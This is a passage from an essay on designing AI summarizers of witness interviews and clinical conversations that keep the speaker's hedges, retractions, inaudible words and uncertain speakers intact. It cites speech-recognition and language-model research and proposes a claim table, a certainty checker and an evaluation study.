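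GPT-3.5 benefited slightly from the alternatives when the prompt included one worked example, with exactly correct answers rising from 43.0% to 44.7%. Without the example, it did slightly worse than with the ordinary transcript, and the smaller models generally did no better or did worse. These models are now very old, and current ones may handle alternatives better. A more lasting limitation is that the format can't show that there may have been no word at all, which is the most important alternative when the recogniser may have invented a "yeah".

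Comparing transcripts from several recognisers is another way to find doubtful words. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) lines up the transcripts from three recognisers, writes out the disagreements as text, and has a language model choose between the versions. A system for official records could show the disagreements to a person instead. Agreement wouldn't prove that the words are right, though, since some newer recognisers were trained on Whisper's transcripts and may repeat its mistakes.

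Much of this research aims to correct transcripts rather than preserve doubt about them. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), for example, tries giving a language model each word's confidence score so that it can correct words with low scores. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes one method in which a language model received a single transcript and made it less accurate. In another, the model received a list of alternative transcripts and produced one more accurate than any on the list.

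That second result is impressive, but it means the model wrote wordings that were not in the recogniser's output. In a witness statement, such a wording is a guess from context, even if usually a good one. The system should keep the recogniser's version next to the correction so that a later reader can see what changed.

Showing alternatives to a human checker is risky too. An officer who sees "took / moved" may hear one of those words, just as Fraser's listeners heard the phrases she suggested. It would probably be better for the officer to play the clip and type what they hear before seeing any suggestions.

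### A separate entry for each claim

Before writing any prose, the system could turn the marked transcript into a list of claims. Each entry would contain:

- the proposition, in neutral words
- who said it, and the question they were answering
- their exact words, with every hedge and correction
- any hearing uncertainty, and any doubt about whom or what the words refer to
- the event status: done, planned, offered, asked about or taken back
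- a link to the start and end of the passage in the audio

Existing labeling schemes cover some of this uncertainty. Du and colleagues' five levels for clinical documents distinguish "possible pneumonia" from "rule out pneumonia", and the scheme for parliamentary debates marks how firmly a politician commits to a claim. But both apply to finished text, where every word is legible, so they would need extra fields for inaudible words and unknown speakers when used on recorded speech.

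Mislabelling the speaker can change what kind of evidence a claim is. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) notes that if software attributes a patient's reported symptom to the clinician, a complaint becomes a clinical finding. The system should therefore be able to record the speaker as "unknown".

*AegisVox* (2026), a paper on protecting privacy in long recordings, includes a prompt instructing GPT-5.4 to write a clinical note that preserves negation, uncertainty, timing, speaker roles and "the final state after corrections". The prompt requires an exact, unbroken quote from the transcript for every item and allows sections to stay empty.

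Requiring a quote lets software check that the words appear in the transcript, but a genuine quote can still mislead. The missing-car witness said "Danny took the", so a claim that Danny took the keys could pass the check. The quote would have to include the correction that followed, "no, he was going to take the keys", and the system would also have to look for corrections much later in the interview.

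The entry should keep a hedge in the speaker's words rather than convert it to a number. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They removed ratings that looked careless or fell too far from the average. About a quarter remained, which was enough for only 1,622 sentences. A small model they trained to predict the ratings was typically off by about seven points, but that error is small partly because the filtering had already removed much of the disagreement between people.

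### Asking before the speaker leaves

Ambiguities are best settled while the speaker is still present. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drafts a medical record, asks the clinician a question of at most 20 words, and updates the draft. In one example, a patient's statement of how long their chest pain had lasted was unintelligible. The clinician's answer to one question supplied the missing duration and raised the note's completeness score from 67 to 82 out of 100.

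The average gains were smaller. On 3,000 real visits, asking up to five questions raised completeness from 46.9 to 48.8. On a public set of consultations in which the researchers had replaced some details with vague phrases such as "same as last time", completeness rose from 67.7 to 74.0. The "clinician" was a language model with access to the correct answers, so a busy human might be less helpful.

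About 9% of the questions on real visits made the record worse. In 40% of those cases, the answer added nothing new, but the model rewrote the record anyway. In another 32%, the answer included a detail the source didn't support. Some of the questions called for more precision than the conversation contained, much as a police officer's question can push a witness into guessing.

The format's five-word limit on answers could make witnesses sound more certain than they are. "About ten, maybe" would fit, but an explanation of why the witness is unsure would not. A version for police interviews should allow longer answers and accept "I don't know". It should also ask open questions such as "What did he do with the car?", which are much safer than closed ones such as "Did he take the car?"

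### Writing and checking the text

The summarizer could then write from the list of claims. It should attribute each claim to its speaker and quote the words that determine how strong it is. Quotation works better for these few phrases than for the whole record, because a record built from selected sentences can leave out important ones.

Fields with no answer should stay blank, with the reason noted. "Not asked", "asked, but she didn't know" and "answer inaudible" call for different follow-up. Whoever writes the record should also be able to leave these as final answers. One version of Axon's system instead makes officers edit every placeholder before they can continue.

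Telling a model to preserve certainty helps but leaves many errors, so the text also needs checking. The method that Belem and colleagues used to measure certainty distortion could become a filter:

1. For each sentence, software finds the full passage behind it, including the question and any later correction.
2. The judge model compares how certain the two sound.
3. If the new sentence is firmer, the summarizer rewrites it.
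4. If the rewrite also fails, the system inserts the speaker's own words.

Belem and colleagues tested the comparison and suggest using a checker to reject or rank rewrites, but they haven't tried this. Suppose 40% of a summarizer's sentences are too firm and the rest are faithful. If the checker catches 91% of the overly firm sentences and wrongly rejects 9% of the faithful ones, as it did in its early trial, only about 6% of the sentences that pass would be too firm.

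Testimony would probably give worse results. The researchers deliberately strengthened the trial sentences and validated the judge only for pairs of texts that make the same claim. If the software retrieved "I think Danny took the" without the correction that follows, the judge could approve "She thinks Danny took the keys", because it is no firmer than the fragment. Belem and colleagues also tried the judge on 160 pairs of whole documents with deliberate changes in certainty. Its answers generally went in the right direction, but the team hasn't compared them with people's judgements.

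Asking a checker several specific questions seems to work better than asking for one verdict. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, specific questions and a small model trained on English examples raised balanced accuracy from 76.7% to 81.6% on one set of answers, and from 70.1% to 74.9% on news summaries. That method combines the scores into an overall judgement, but for an official record, whether the summary preserves the speaker's certainty should be a separate requirement, so that correct names and dates can't make up for a missing "maybe".

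The checker's instructions also affect which errors it flags. In one rubric, Fox and colleagues tell a model not to flag omissions or "light synthesis", meaning a conclusion that follows directly from what people said. This avoids pointless complaints about normal clinical writing, but it is too lenient for testimony. Checking against a transcript also can't detect words that the recogniser got wrong, so a person still has to listen to the doubtful passages.

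### The model's doubt and the speaker's doubt

Most research on training language models to hedge concerns the models' doubt about their own answers, not how they report other people's doubt. Tao and colleagues, for instance, trained a small model to use phrases such as "probably" when answering factual questions, and its expressed confidence became a better guide to whether it was right.

That skill could even be harmful in a summarizer. A model can be almost certain that a witness said "I think it was Danny", and if it bases its wording on its own confidence, it may write "It was Danny". The record has to show the two kinds of doubt independently:

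| | The name is clear on the recording | The name is hard to hear |
|---|---|---|
| **The witness is sure** | She said it was definitely Danny. | She said it was definitely [Danny?]. |
| **The witness is unsure** | She said, "I think it was Danny." | She said, "I think it was [Danny?]." |

Software should use fixed marks to show its own uncertainty, because a model's ordinary hedges don't have stable meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. They calculated the average confidence of the statements containing each hedge, such as "I think".

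On a scale from 0 to 1, these averages differed from GPT-5's actual confidence by 0.11 on similar questions, but by 0.26 on a different set. So if a summarizer adds a "possibly" that the witness didn't say, a reader can't tell how unsure the model was, and may also attribute the word to the witness.

Training a model to preserve a source's hedges would require different training examples. Belem and colleagues suggest showing models rewrites that keep the original certainty, or penalising changes in certainty during training, but they haven't tested either. The penalty would have to cover both added and lost certainty, or the model could learn to hedge everything. Developers could train on pairs of statements that differ only in a hedge, such as "It was Danny" and "I think it was Danny", and reward the model only when its summaries preserve the difference. The examples should also include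 retractions and inaudible words, since a model trained on tidy scientific sentences might learn to copy "may" but still miss a retraction such as "no, he was going to".

### The missing-car answer, rewritten

The following illustration applies this design to the constructed answer from the opening section. The audio times are invented too.

| Claim | Words on the recording | What is unclear | Status | Audio |
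|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny took the keys | "I think Danny took the, no" | Nothing in the words | Taken back | 14:02 |
| Danny was going to take the keys | "he was going to take the keys" | Whether "I think" still applies | Planned; she doesn't say whether he did it | 14:04 |
| Lee was there | "Lee was there as well" | Nothing in the words | Stated as fact | 14:07 |
| Danny or Lee did something involving the car | "he [inaudible: 1 word] the car, about ten, maybe" | The verb, who "he" is, and the exact time | Unknown | 14:09 |
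| Someone drove off | An officer: "So he drove off?" [overlap] [speaker unknown]: "yeah" | Who said "yeah", and whether it was an answer | Asked about | 14:11 |

The record could then read:

> The witness said, "I think Danny took the, no, he was going to take the keys." She did not say whether he took them. She said Lee was there too, and then said, "he [one word inaudible] the car, about ten, maybe". "He" could be Danny or Lee, and she did not say whether "ten" meant morning or evening. As she was finishing, an officer asked, "So he drove off?" Someone said "yeah", but it is unclear who.

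If the witness is still available, the table also gives the officer three questions to ask: what happened to the keys, who did what with the car, and when.

### The costs

The new version is about six times as long as "Danny took the keys and drove off in the car at 10 p.m.", and nearly three times as long as the witness's answer. A busy prosecutor can't be expected to read a whole hour's interview written up this way. This length makes sense only for claims that could affect a decision, and routine details can be summarized as usual. A short version for the top of the file could read: "The witness said Danny 'was going to take the keys'. What happened to the car is unclear." This leaves out her "I think", so it should link to the longer version.

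Too many flags would make the record unusable. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, the moderate setting highlighted about 4% of words and the high one 13–21%. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour interview would have about 180 flags at the moderate setting and roughly 600 to 950 at the high one. A system could flag only names, verbs, negations, numbers and times, but it would sometimes leave out a doubt that turned out to matter. At the moderate setting, people were also more likely to change a highlighted word than an unhighlighted one, so a wrong word without a flag may get less scrutiny.

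Too much hedging can make a record understate a speaker's certainty, just as too little can overstate it. If every sentence contains "reportedly" or "possibly", a witness's firm identification looks as weak as her guess about the time. This could also be unfair to her, because readers can judge hesitant speakers harshly. The record should include only the hedges she used and attach each one to the claim she hedged.

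Confidence scores don't belong in the version that most people read. A note such as "check audio" is less exact but more useful there. Someone who sees "can't (75%)" could easily think there was a 75% chance that the witness couldn't see the man. In the worked example, the number was the average of two token probabilities, one near 100% and the other near 50%.

Keeping the audio takes little storage but is intrusive. At 32 kilobits per second, which is adequate for speech, an hour takes up about 14 megabytes. But a recording of a medical consultation or a child's conversation with a social worker contains the speaker's voice and everything that the written record left out for good reasons. Organizations would need to restrict access, log each playback, and set a deletion date. Keeping only short clips of doubtful passages would be less intrusive, but a clip might not include a correction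 that the speaker made later.

Once someone deletes the audio, the links stop working and nobody can resolve the remaining doubts, even if the first AI draft survives. The case for keeping audio is strongest where the record could lead to someone losing their liberty or the care of their child. In those cases, the audio should probably last as long as anyone can challenge the decision. For a routine medical appointment, a patient might reasonably prefer early deletion, even though the note would be harder to check.

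### A test on real overlapping speech

To test the whole design, researchers could have police officers interview volunteers who had watched a staged incident. Each person would wear a microphone, and a recorder on the table would capture the kind of audio a summarizer normally receives. The interruptions would be natural, but the separate microphones would usually show who said "yeah".

Two trained listeners would independently list the claims in each interview, with their speakers, hedges and event status, and note any disagreement they couldn't resolve. They would work from the separate microphones to establish what people said, and other listeners would do the same from the table recording to establish what that audio supports. If the verb "moved" is audible only on the witness's own microphone, a system that had only the table recording should enter "inaudible", because a confident "moved"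 would be a guess even if it was correct.

The researchers would then produce four records of every interview: one from an ordinary summarizer, one from the same summarizer instructed to preserve certainty, one from the full design, and a statement written by the officer. Judges who didn't know how each record was produced would compare it with the lists.

The main result would be the share of tentative, withdrawn or inaudible claims that each record presented as firm. The judges would also have to count omitted claims, wrong speakers, and firm claims that the record weakened. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by adding "possibly" to everything or leaving out every difficult claim. If claims were independent, about 80 doubtful claims per method would usually be enough to detect a fall in the main result from 40% to 20%. Claims from the same interview are not independent, so the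 study would need more, spread over many interviews.

*WER is Unaware* (2025) rates transcription errors in medical conversations by how they change the reader's understanding of the patient's condition: 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 for a change with significant clinical impact. Judges could use the same scale to rate errors in the record of a witness's account by their effect on a charging decision.

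Finally, prosecutors and officers who weren't at the interviews should read the records and say what each witness claimed. For the missing-car answer, they should say that they can't tell whether anyone drove off, but still accept that the witness placed Lee there. The researchers should also give them only as much reading time as they would have at work, since a prosecutor with fifteen cases on the list may never reach the sentence about the "yeah".
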